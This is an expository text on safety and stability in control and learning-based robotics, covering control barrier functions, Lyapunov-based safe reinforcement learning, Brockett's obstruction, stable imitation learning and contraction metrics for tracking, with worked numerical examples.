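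A control barrier function imposes the safety requirement without asking for convergence. Let h(x) be zero or positive exactly at the states where the system is supposed to stay. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a smooth boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. The form that Ames and co-authors developed from 2014 extends this test to the interior. For every state there must be an admissible action with

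dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

In the clipped example, take |x| ≤ 0.9 as the safe set, h = 0.81 − x² and α(h) = h. The barrier condition leaves the controller much more freedom than the requirement that V = x² fall:

| State x | Actions that lower V | Actions that meet the barrier condition |
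|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | u < −0.1 | all |
| 0.5 | u < −0.5 | u ≤ 0.06 |
| 0.7 | u < −0.7 | u ≤ −0.47 |
| 0.9 | u < −0.9 | u ≤ −0.9 |

At 0.5 the controller may hold the state still with u = −0.5 forever. At the edge the two conditions almost coincide.

If the designer instead asks for |x| ≤ 1.1, the condition at the edge becomes u ≤ −1.1, which the actuator cannot deliver. Kim calls such an h a candidate and finds that engineers often treat candidates as valid barrier functions without checking the actuator's limits. A typical case is a vehicle that must not hit a wall, where requiring a positive distance to the wall is not enough. A vehicle approaching at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres, so a vehicle 30 metres from the wall meets the requirement but can no longer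 avoid the crash under any controller.

A valid barrier function must therefore also exclude states from which the system cannot recover. The theory of Ames and colleagues includes a form of asymptotic stability. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the condition forces h to rise and the state returns towards the set. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a system out of the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) extends the result to persistent disturbances, under which a slightly larger set stays forward invariant. Barrier functions do not require convergence to a particular state within the set.

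### Two conditions in one quadratic program

A controller can pursue both goals by solving a small optimisation problem at every moment. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines a Lyapunov condition for performance with a barrier condition for safety. In the form that Ames and colleagues give, the controller chooses the action u and an extra number δ that

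minimise ½uᵀHu + pδ²

subject to dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + δ and dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The matrix H determines how heavily control effort is penalized, and γ sets how fast V should fall. The controller may miss the required fall in V by an amount δ, with a penalty weighted by p. If the dynamics are affine in u, both rates of change are too, and the problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

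Adaptive cruise control shows why δ is needed. Suppose the driver has set a speed of 30 metres per second, the car ahead is travelling at 20, and the controller must keep a gap of at least two seconds. Then h = D − 2v, where D is the distance to the car ahead and v is the speed. At v = 20 and D = 40, h is zero, and the barrier condition forbids any acceleration. The Lyapunov condition, with V = (v − 30)², requires acceleration. Without δ, the program therefore has no solution and the controller has no defined output. With δ, the car keeps the two-second gap and stays below the set speed while the slower car is ahead.

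Alpern and Schneider's distinction between safety and liveness explains why designers usually relax the Lyapunov condition rather than the collision constraint. A car can make up for a delay later, but it cannot undo a collision. However, the slack term that relaxes the condition allows unlimited delay, so the optimization program no longer guarantees convergence.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that the delay can last forever. In its example, a robot moves in a plane and sets its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u. It should reach the origin while avoiding a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V = 3x₁² + ½x₂². At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), V would fall only if the robot moved downwards, which the barrier condition forbids.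 The optimal solution is to stand still and use the slack variable δ to relax the requirement that V decrease.

Whether nearby trajectories end up at this point depends on how V varies around the disc's edge. Measured by the angle φ from the top, its value there is

V = 11.25 + 4.5 cos φ − 5.625 cos² φ.

Along the edge of the disc, V is 10.125 at the top, rises to 12.15 at about 66 degrees on either side, and falls to 1.125 at the bottom. A robot near the top would have to raise V to get round the disc, but the program moves it along the edge in the direction that lowers V, back to the top. The top is therefore an asymptotically stable equilibrium, though not the desired one. In the paper's simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the origin. With the round function V = ½‖x‖², V would be highest at the top of the edge, so a robot slightly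 to one side would slide off and continue to the origin.

Reis and colleagues add a third condition and let the controller rotate V around the origin, so that the push towards the goal never points straight into the obstacle at its boundary. They prove that this removes the boundary equilibria for a class of systems. In their simulations, all trajectories reached the origin. The Lyapunov condition is still a soft constraint, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

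In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Du, Han and colleagues (2023) saw a simulated quadrotor get stuck in the same way, in front of a wall between it and its target. They instead train a single function that is zero at the goal, below a threshold at safe states and at or above it at unsafe ones. If such a function decreases along every trajectory, the robot avoids unsafe states and reaches the goal, and no second condition can conflict with this one. Their learned function only approximates this ideal and classified some unsafe corners of the obstacles as safe, but their method caused fewer violations during training than the learning methods they compared it with.

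### Stability as one kind of safety constraint

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, offer a classification that accommodates both meanings. They list three kinds of safety constraint. State constraints keep a car in its lane, input constraints respect the limits of its actuators, and stability guarantees make its motion converge, for example to a desired path. For each constraint they then ask how strong the guarantee is:

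| Level | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| III | The constraint always holds |
| II | The constraint holds with at least a stated probability |
| I | The controller is encouraged to satisfy the constraint |

Aswani and colleagues' limits on the state belong at level III, provided their bound on the model error is correct. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theoretical certificates belong at level II. Brunke and colleagues write their constraints as inequalities at each step over a finite time. Convergence does not fit that form directly, but the condition that V decrease at each step does.

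Brunke and colleagues state the level II probability for each step separately. If a constraint holds with probability 99.9% at each step and violations are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of having no violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the stricter alternative, a bound on the probability that the state ever leaves the safe set.

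Level I includes penalties for violations and limits on their expected total cost. Suppose each step in a forbidden state adds 1 to this total, and the expected total must stay below 0.2. A policy that spends one step there in one of every ten runs meets the limit, and so does a policy that spends 100 steps there in one of every thousand runs. Kim calls systems trained with penalties "safety-informed" at best, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

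### When "Lyapunov" refers to a cost limit

Some reinforcement-learning methods use Lyapunov functions to enforce limits of this weakest kind. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yinlam Chow and co-authors consider tasks in which the expected total of some cost d must not exceed a budget d₀. Their Lyapunov function v satisfies

v(x) ≥ d(x) + E[v(x′)] and v(x₀) ≤ d₀,

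where x′ is the next state and E the average over chance. One can think of v as the budget that remains. At each step it must fall, on average, by at least the cost just incurred. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total cost is at most v(x₀), and therefore at most d₀, provided v never becomes negative.

Unlike Lyapunov's original function, the one Chow and co-authors use need not decrease where the cost is zero, so a robot could circle through cost-free states until the end of the run. Their method has a practical advantage over common penalty methods. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), which extends the method to continuous actions, notes that penalty methods make no guarantee about the policies they try during training. Chow and co-authors prove that their method always returns a policy within the cost budget. But this guarantee concerns an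 average over runs, and it doesn't imply that the system converges or that any particular run avoids the forbidden states.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Papers on barrier functions now mostly reserve "safety" for constraint satisfaction. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) equates it with forward invariance and describes asymptotic stability as a stronger guarantee that is often desirable. *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the word to mean constraint satisfaction and calls this usage common in the field. Reviews of reinforcement learning use the word less strictly. Kushwaha and Biron define a safe system as one that never enters an unsafe set, then extend the notion to stability. They list deadlock and conflicts between Lyapunov and barrier conditions among the open problems.

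Angela Schoellig's publications show the change in usage. She co-wrote the 2017 paper that defined safety through stability, and the survey by Brunke and colleagues that treated stability as one kind of safety constraint. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) treats stability and safety as separate properties, both of which a learned controller may need.

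Engineers can avoid the dispute by writing each requirement in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, must eventually visit the break room, and must keep returning to two offices. They classify only the conference room rule as safety. In the same notation, convergence means that for every distance ε, the state is eventually always within ε of the equilibrium.

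## Reaching a goal as convergence to an equilibrium

A robot that has to visit the break room is finished once it gets there, but most physical goals also require the system to stay at the target. A drone should hover at its assigned point, and a robot arm should hold a cup above the saucer. Engineers express such a goal by making the target state an asymptotically stable equilibrium.

### From a goal to a stability requirement

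Let x* be the goal state. The designer first describes the system by its deviation from the goal, e = x − x*, which puts the goal at e = 0. The designer then checks that some admissible action u* holds the system at the goal, which in continuous time means f(x*, u*) = 0. Finally, every intended starting state must lie in the goal's region of attraction.

In the system dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, holding the state at the goal x* = 0.5 takes an action of −0.5. With the controller u = −0.5 − 2e, clipped to the limits, the deviation e = x − 0.5 follows de/dt = −e near the goal. The region of attraction is still −1 < x < 1, but the goal is now only 0.5 from its upper edge. The state returns to the goal if it is pushed to 0.9, but never returns if it is pushed to 1.1. A goal at 1.2 fails the check because holding the state there would take an action of −1.2.

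An aeroplane fails the same check for any fixed position, since it cannot stop in the air. The designer can leave horizontal position out of the state and require a constant altitude and speed, or choose a goal set, such as a band of altitudes.

One successful run shows that the system can reach the goal from one starting state. Asymptotic stability still applies if the system is pushed later, because the state after the push is a new starting state. It also requires the system to stay at the goal, which a run that ends on arrival does not test.

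Asymptotic stability does not guarantee that the system reaches the goal by a certain time. In the example, the deviation halves every 0.7 time units and never becomes exactly zero, so engineers usually count the goal as reached once the deviation is within some tolerance. A user who needs the system to arrive by a certain time also has to require a guaranteed rate of convergence. Asymptotic stability also doesn't constrain the path, so the robot hand in the earlier example could hit a bystander while converging to its target. If the goal moves, the state has to converge to a trajectory instead of a point.

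### Why no continuous policy can park a car

Some goals pass the check for a holding action, and the system can reach them from anywhere, yet no continuous controller makes them asymptotically stable. The standard example is a wheeled vehicle with position (x, y) and heading θ, which drives at speed v and turns at rate ω:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

The goal is for the car to stand at the origin with heading zero. The car can get there even from directly beside it, as when a driver parallel-parks.

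In 1983 Roger Brockett published a condition that a system must meet to have a continuous stabilising controller whose action depends only on the state, not on time. In the local form given in *Stability and stabilization*, states and actions near the equilibrium must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity. The car fails this condition because it cannot move purely sideways while facing nearly forward. That would require v cos θ = 0 and v sin θ ≠ 0, but cos θ is not zero at such angles, so the first equation holds only if v = 0.

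A steady push shows why the condition is necessary. A push of 0.1 moved the clipped system's resting point to 0.1 but did not remove it. Likewise, any continuous closed loop with an asymptotically stable equilibrium still has a resting point nearby under a small enough constant push. But if a steady push acts sideways on the car, the car could rest near the goal only by driving sideways to cancel the push, which it cannot do. A continuous closed loop for the car therefore cannot be asymptotically stable at the goal, even without the push.

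Brockett's proof assumed a differentiable closed loop. *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* (2023) notes that Jerzy Zabczyk extended it to continuous closed loops with unique trajectories. The extension covers neural network policies with the usual activation functions. Regardless of the network's size or training time, some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the parking position will either fail to converge to it or first move a fixed distance away. For the same reason, no such policy can stabilise the system in which u moves one variable and u³ the other, which Allan and Rawlings stabilised with a discontinuous controller.

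Designers have several ways out, each with a cost. One is to give up control of the final heading. Let p be how far the target lies ahead of the car and q how far it lies to the left. With v = p and ω = q,

dp/dt = −p + q², dq/dt = −pq,

and V = (p² + q²)/2 changes at the rate −p². By LaSalle's theorem the car always reaches the target, though it arrives facing whichever way it happens to. It is also slow. Near the target, p settles at about q², so q follows dq/dt = −q³, which converges but not exponentially.

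A policy that must also control the heading can take time as an extra input, switch discontinuously or act randomly. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) explores random policies, which aim to shape the probability distribution of the state. Switching is common in practice, but a discontinuous controller may tolerate no disturbance, as with Teel's two-step planner.

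A system can meet Brockett's condition and still have no stabilising controller. Some systems meet it but fail a stricter condition that Jean-Michel Coron found later. *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (2026) observes that Brockett's condition is arguably easier to work with.

### Why no continuous policy recovers every orientation

Rotation causes a different problem by limiting the region of attraction. Consider a satellite that turns about one axis, with a controller that sets its turning rate. To reach the goal angle, it must turn clockwise from one side and anticlockwise from the other. The direction must therefore switch somewhere on the far side of the circle, and if the controller is continuous, the turning rate is zero there. A satellite that starts at that angle stays there, so the region of attraction does not include every orientation.

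In 2000 Sanjay Bhat and Dennis Bernstein established the corresponding result for rotation in three dimensions. *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* (2017) states their theorem that no continuous, time-invariant controller can make any orientation globally asymptotically stable. Such a controller can at best achieve convergence from all orientations except a thin set.

A random test start will practically never land exactly on that set, so a continuous neural policy can succeed in every trial and still have orientations from which it never recovers. Starts close to the set recover slowly. If the satellite turns at the rate −sin θ, the first quarter turn takes about 5 time units when it starts one degree off the opposite orientation, and about 19 when it starts a millionth of a degree off.

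The choice of input can make convergence worse. Many controllers describe orientation by a quaternion, a list of four numbers, q, where q and −q represent the same orientation. A policy trained to bring q to one value may treat the negative of that value as far from the goal. A body that starts almost at the right orientation may then make nearly a full turn before it stops, which control engineers call unwinding.

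A discontinuous controller can avoid unwinding by always turning the shorter way. But when the body is about half a turn from the goal, small measurement errors can make the controller keep switching direction. *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017) warns that arbitrarily small noise may make such a controller chatter. A common remedy is to store the current direction of turning and change it only when the other direction is shorter by a set margin. *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) notes that a wider margin gives more protection from noise but allows more unnecessary turning.

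### Motions learned from demonstration

A person can teach a robot arm a task by guiding it through the motion a few times. A learning algorithm then fits a vector field to the recordings. The field gives a velocity for every position ξ of the hand, and the robot moves at that velocity. If the hand slips or the target moves, the field already gives the right velocity for the new situation, so the robot needs no new plan.

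An ordinary fit does not guarantee that the arrows lead to the target. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, fitted three standard regression methods to the same three demonstrations in the plane. All three fields had false resting points, one of them right next to the target. Their own method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems or SEDS, builds the field from K linear rules,

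dξ/dt = Σ hₖ(ξ)(Aₖξ + bₖ),

where the weights hₖ(ξ) are positive, sum to 1 and depend on how close ξ is to the data behind each rule.

Stable rules can add up to an unstable field. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give the example

A₁ = [−1, −10; 1, −1], A₂ = [−1, 1; −10, −1],

with a semicolon between the rows. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 3.16i, so each rule alone spirals in to the origin. Their equal mixture is [−1, −4.5; −4.5, −1], which has an eigenvalue of 3.5, and almost every motion runs off to infinity.

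SEDS therefore places two constraints on every rule. First, bₖ = −Aₖξ*, so each rule gives zero velocity at the target ξ*. Second, Aₖ + Aₖᵀ must be negative definite, which means that each rule alone always reduces the distance to the target. With V = ½‖ξ − ξ*‖²,

dV/dt = Σ hₖ(ξ)(ξ − ξ*)ᵀAₖ(ξ − ξ*),

and every term is negative away from the target. The target is then globally asymptotically stable whatever the weights. The training algorithm searches for the parameters that make the demonstrations most likely among those that meet the constraints.

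Khansari-Zadeh and Billard tested the method on 20 handwriting motions and two robots. A Katana-T industrial arm learned from six demonstrations to put blocks into a container, using six rules. When the target moved 1.5 seconds into the motion, the field redirected the arm at once. The humanoid robot iCub learned a semi-spiral and a loop that crosses itself. For the loop, ξ had to include the hand's velocity, because the hand passes through the crossing point in two directions.

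In one test, the Katana-T started to the left of the container, where no demonstrations had been given. It went around the container and reached its goal from the right. The proof guarantees that it reaches the goal, but it took a path a person would be unlikely to choose, and more demonstrations were needed to correct the path.

The proof covers only the planned motion, not how the machine carries it out. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume that a separate low-level controller turns velocities into motor commands and is input-to-state stable.

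### The price in accuracy and the neural successors

SEDS reaches the target from any starting point because the distance to the target always decreases, but this also limits the motions it can imitate. For example, no SEDS model can reproduce the motion of a person lifting an object out of a box if the hand moves from 10 to 12 centimetres from the target to clear the rim. *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that this limitation applies to all motions that temporarily move away from the target. *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024) mentions the letters S and W as examples of handwriting that SEDS reproduces imperfectly. In Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's comparison on the 20 handwriting motions, the most accurate method was Gaussian process regression, which does not guarantee stability.

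Later methods keep the guarantee but measure progress differently. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) describes several of them. In 2014, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard replaced the plain distance with a sum of asymmetric quadratic functions fitted to the demonstrations, and in 2018, Figueroa and Billard used a quadratic function with adjustable parameters. With these methods, the hand can move away from the target as long as the learned V keeps decreasing.

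Other methods start from a simple field that converges to the target and warp the space with a smooth, invertible map until the field's paths match the demonstrations. A path that approaches the target before the map is applied still approaches it afterwards, so the warped field also converges. *ImitationFlow* (2020) uses a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, as the map.

A third approach lets a neural network output any velocity f₀(x) and then corrects it. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, describe the usual correction, which uses a second network for V:

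f = f₀ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f₀ + αV) / ‖∇V‖².

If V already falls at the rate αV or faster, the formula leaves the velocity unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts just enough along the gradient of V to make V fall at that rate. For example, if V = ½‖x‖² and α = 1, then at the state (1, 0) the network might output the velocity (0.5, 1), which leads away from the target. The formula changes this velocity to (−0.5, 1), leaving the sideways part unchanged.

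Harting and colleagues object that this correction forces convergence from every starting point, even when the motion being imitated converges only from a bounded region. The clipped system rests at x = 1 and diverges beyond it, so a globally convergent model of it must be wrong there. They make the rate at which V must fall proportional to 1 − V², which vanishes where V = 1, so the model's region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1. They also prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium as closely as desired on its region of attraction. In principle, then, the stability constraint itself does not reduce accuracy, although training may still find a poor fit.

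Asymptotic stability only requires the robot to converge to the end point, so a more flexible V does not make it return to the demonstrated path after a push. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) tested a controller that steers the robot back to the path, using handwriting motions under five kinds of disturbance. Adding this controller to SEDS cut the deviation in shape to between 1% and 26% of what SEDS alone produced.

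### Learning with a known controller in reserve

In reinforcement learning, designers often have a controller that reaches the goal, but slowly or wastefully. Pavel Osinenko and co-authors have developed several agents that try to improve on such a controller without losing its guarantee of reaching the goal. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) notes that arbitrary switching can fail even between two policies that each reach the goal, so these agents, like Perkins and Barto's controllers, need a rule for switching.

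*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) presents Critic as Lyapunov Function (CALF), a method that uses the critic to switch between a learned action and a known controller. The critic is the learning algorithm's estimate of the total future cost from a state. At every step, the algorithm tries to refit the critic so that its value at the current state is at least ν below the last accepted value and within fixed bounds that grow with the distance from the goal. If it finds such a fit, the agent uses its learned action; otherwise, the known controller acts for that step.

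The theorem holds because the critic's value cannot go below zero, so it can fall by ν only finitely many times. After the last such decrease, the known controller acts alone, and the system reaches the goal with at least the probability that this controller provides. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the learned policy is. The theorem preserves only convergence, so the learned actions may first take the system far from the goal.

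Yaremenko and colleagues tested CALF on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that cannot move sideways. It had to drive from (−1, −1) to the origin, starting and ending with heading zero, and a slow zone lay on the straight line between the two points. Brockett's theorem implies that no continuous policy could make this goal asymptotically stable. The known controller came from a paper on discontinuous control, and CALF's switching is also discontinuous. CALF reached the goal in every episode over 20 random seeds. The same algorithm without the known controller succeeded in about half, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in at most 30%. PPO had only a small network and few episodes, so comparing CALF with the version that lacks the known controller is more informative.

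The perfect score does not follow from the theorem. In the experiment, ν was one millionth and the critic's first value was at least 0.2, so the proof allows about 200,000 learned actions before the known controller takes over for good, far more than the 500 steps in an episode.

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, apply the idea to a policy that has finished training. Here the critic predicts reward, so higher is better. The wrapper uses the learned policy when the critic's value exceeds its previous record by a set amount, and otherwise with a probability that shrinks over time. In all other cases, and inside the goal set, the known controller acts. They ran 100 simulated trials per task. With well-trained policies and a cautious setting, the average returns and success rates were:

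| Task | Known controller | Learned policy | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| cart-pole swing-up | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

The wrapper did better than either the learned policy or the known controller, because it used the policy where the policy was good and the controller to finish reaching the goal. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still always reached the goal, but its average return fell to −1,889, far below that of the known controller alone.

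A guarantee without a deadline can hold even when the robot rarely reaches the goal within a trial. In a fourth task, a mobile robot may collect a moving treasure on its way to the goal. At the second-boldest setting, with a well-trained policy, the robot ended only 6% of its trials in the goal set, although the theorem's conditions hold at this setting too. Even at the last of the 1,000 steps, the wrapper still chose the learned policy nearly half the time when the robot was outside the goal, so the known controller had no chance to finish. The average return was 34.0, almost the same as the 34.3 at a more cautious setting where the robot reached the goal in 98% of trials, so the return did not reveal the failure.

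### Reaching, stabilising and avoiding

CALF and the wrapper do not keep the system out of forbidden states. Reach-avoid methods look for a policy that brings the system into a goal set without first entering an avoid set of forbidden states, but they don't require the system to stay in the goal set. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) defines a stricter problem, in which the distance to the goal set must tend to zero and the state must never enter the avoid set. The policy should achieve this from as many starting states as possible.

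A cart example illustrates the difference between reaching a goal and stopping there. The cart has position p, speed v and an acceleration between −1 and 1, and must get to p = 1. From rest at p = 0, the fastest way to reach p = 1 is full acceleration, which takes 1.4 time units. The cart then crosses at speed 1.4 and needs another unit of distance to stop. To arrive at rest, it must brake from the halfway point, and the whole trip takes 2 time units. A policy that only minimises the time to the next crossing makes the cart turn round and cross p = 1 again and again, without ever stopping there.

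So and Fan assign a cost l(x) to each step outside the goal set and look for the policy with the lowest total cost, V. If V is finite, the state cannot stay away from the goal, and since V falls by exactly l(x) at each step, it is a Lyapunov function under mild conditions. The policy must also keep h(x) ≤ 0 at all times, where h is positive in the avoid set. A common method of enforcing this constraint adds violations to the cost, with a weight that grows as long as any violation remains. If a violation is unavoidable from some starting states, the weight grows without limit and training breaks down.

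So and Fan instead give the policy a cost budget z as an extra input and train it to minimise

max(largest h along the trajectory, total cost − z).

When the budget is large, the first term dominates and the policy concentrates on safety, whereas a small budget makes it concentrate on the goal. After training, a search finds the smallest budget for each state that keeps the maximum at or below zero, and another network learns to predict that budget.

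The method was tested on a simulated one-legged hopper with 12 state variables and an F-16 fighter with 17. The F-16 had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground inside a corridor 400 feet wide. A system counted as settled if it stayed in the goal set for the last 50 steps.

| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: settled | F-16: safe | F-16: settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 89% | 0% | 92% |
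| PPO, fixed penalty | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| PPO, growing penalty | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| So and Fan | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

The growing penalty kept the F-16 as safe as So and Fan's method did, but almost never brought it to its target altitude. The separate safety and settling rates for their method imply that at least 66% of the F-16's trials were both safe and settled. Safety may have been impossible from some starting states, so the best achievable rate is unknown. So and Fan prove no guarantees for the learned policies, and their method does not account for errors in the simulator.

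Reach-avoid suits tasks that end on arrival, such as flying through a gate or docking with a port that latches on contact. The classical methods for it use a grid to compute the set of starting states that lead to success, and So and Fan say this is limited in practice to systems with at most five state variables. Hovering, holding an altitude or standing still needs stabilise-avoid if there are also states to avoid. The wrapper fits tasks that have a known, reliable controller, no forbidden states in the way, and enough time for that controller to finish.

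A designer can also use a reach-avoid policy to bring the system into a set inside the region of attraction of a second controller, which then holds the system at the goal. Perkins and Barto's pendulum would have needed such a second controller to stay upright.

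## Following a moving reference

When a car drives through a bend, its desired state changes over time. A planner supplies this desired state as a reference trajectory x*(t), and the controller has to bring the car back to it after a gust or a patch of ice. The stability requirement therefore applies to the tracking error e(t) = x(t) − x*(t), and tracking means that e = 0 is asymptotically stable.

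### Why a certificate for one goal does not carry over

The reference must be one the system can follow. *Control Contraction Metrics* (Manchester and Slotine, 2015) defines a target trajectory as a pair, x*(t) and u*(t), that satisfies the system's own equations. The input u*(t) keeps the system on x*(t) once it is there, just as the holding action keeps it at a fixed goal.

In the clipped system dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, following the reference x* = A sin ωt requires an input of amplitude A√(1 + ω²). At ω = 1, a reference of amplitude 0.7 requires an input of amplitude 0.99, which is just within the actuator's limit. A reference of amplitude 0.8 requires 1.13, so the system cannot follow it, even though it can hold any fixed state between −0.8 and 0.8. At ω = 3, the largest amplitude the system can follow is 0.32.

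Even when the system can follow the reference, the error obeys

de/dt = f(x* + e, u) − f(x*, u*),

which contains x*(t) and so changes with time. Take dx/dt = x² + u without actuator limits, and the controller u = u* − 2e. Then

de/dt = (2x* − 2 + e)e.

For a goal at x* = 0, the error converges to zero from any start below 2, as the Lyapunov function V = e² shows. For a goal at x* = 1.5, the same controller gives de/dt = (1 + e)e, so even a tiny positive error grows.

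Sometimes no change of gain would help. Manchester and Slotine give a system with two states and a controller that brings it to the origin exponentially from everywhere. The same system has equilibria at (3, √3) and (3, −√3), but no input can bring it to either one from a state with x₂ = 0, because x₂ then stays at zero whatever the input.

### Comparing neighbouring trajectories

A designer cannot check every possible reference separately. Contraction theory, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine brought to control in 1998, removes the need to do so by comparing each trajectory with its neighbours.

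With gain k, the closed loop in the example is dx/dt = x² − kx + v(t), where v = u* + kx* does not depend on the starting state. Two trajectories a tiny distance δ apart satisfy dδ/dt = (2x − k)δ. With k = 4, the gap shrinks at a rate of at least 1 wherever x ≤ 1.5. This condition depends on the state, not on the reference. The reference is itself the closed-loop trajectory that starts with no error, so the state converges to it as long as both stay below 1.5.

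With several state variables, the designer may measure length with a metric, a positive definite matrix M(x) that can vary with the state. The squared length of a small displacement δ is δᵀM(x)δ. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics, then dδ/dt = Aδ, and the product rule gives

d/dt (δᵀMδ) = δᵀ(dM/dt + AᵀM + MA)δ.

The system is contracting at rate λ > 0 if

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA ⪯ −2λM,

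where ⪯ means that the inequality holds when both sides are multiplied by any δ as above. Every small length then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt).

To get from small lengths to the tracking error, join the state to the reference by the shortest path, measured with M, and let each point on the path move with the system. Every piece of the path shrinks at rate λ, so its whole length does too, and the shortest path at a later time can only be shorter still. The distance D between state and reference therefore satisfies D(t) ≤ D(0)e^(−λt). If the eigenvalues of M always lie between m₁ and m₂, D lies between √m₁‖e‖ and √m₂‖e‖, so

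‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) e^(−λt) ‖e(0)‖.

The square root allows for an initial overshoot. If the inequality holds only in some region, the shortest paths must stay inside that region for the argument to work.

Contraction is a different demand from stability of one equilibrium. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, illustrate this with

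dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁².

The function V = ½‖x‖² proves that the origin is exponentially stable, but ordinary distance does not prove contraction, because the gap between two trajectories that start at x₂ = 3, just either side of x₁ = 0, grows about 2.5-fold before it shrinks. A contracting system can also have unbounded solutions, as in dx/dt = −x + e^t, where all solutions converge to one another while growing without bound. Contraction guarantees that the state follows the reference, and the planner remains responsible for where the reference goes.

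### The tube around the reference

Now add a disturbance of size at most w to dx/dt. It displaces only one end of the shortest path, so it can lengthen the path at a rate of at most √m₂·w. Hence

dD/dt ≤ −λD + √m₂·w,

and solving this and converting back to ordinary distance gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) [‖e(0)‖e^(−λt) + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))].

Once the initial error has decayed, the state stays within √(m₂/m₁)·w/λ of the reference. This region is a tube like the one in Aswani and colleagues' planner. It corresponds to the ultimate bound around an equilibrium, but moves with the reference.

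In the scalar example with k = 4, M is 1 and λ is 1, so a disturbance of up to 0.2 gives a tube of radius 0.2. The reference must stay below 1.3 so that the whole tube lies in the region where the system contracts. The radius is a fairly tight bound on the error, which settles at 0.16 when the reference is held at 1.3 under a constant upward disturbance of 0.2. Raising the gain to 7 raises λ to 4 and reduces the tube's radius to 0.05, although fast dynamics missing from the model limit the gain as before.

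A planner needs no information about the controller beyond the tube. Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.3 metres has λ = 1 per second, no overshoot, and disturbances of up to 0.2 metres per second. Its centre may stray 0.2 metres from the plan, so the planner keeps the planned centre at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. In a doorway 1.2 metres wide, that leaves a strip 0.2 metres wide for the planned centre. If the robot starts 0.5 metres off its reference, the tube's radius is 0.2 + 0.3e^(−t), and the planner must wait at least 1.1 seconds before sending the robot through the middle of the doorway.

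Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, recommend separating the planner from the tracking controller. The planner avoids obstacles as if there were no disturbances, and the controller guarantees how closely the robot follows the plan. When an obstacle moves, only the plan has to change.

### Finding a metric and a controller

The inequality above tests a controller that already exists. Manchester and Slotine asked when a system has any controller that can track all its target trajectories. Let B be the matrix through which the input acts, and let A now be the derivative of the dynamics with the input held fixed. Their condition is that

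δᵀ(dM/dt + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δ < 0 whenever δᵀMB = 0 and δ ≠ 0.

The controller can shrink displacements that have a component along the directions in which it acts. Displacements at right angles to those directions, as measured by M, must shrink without control input. A metric that satisfies this condition is called a control contraction metric.

Rewriting the condition in terms of the inverse of M makes it linear in the unknown, which convex optimisation can then search for. For a system with three states, the search took about 0.4 seconds. The resulting controller converged from (9, 9, 9), whereas a standard linear controller diverged within a few seconds.

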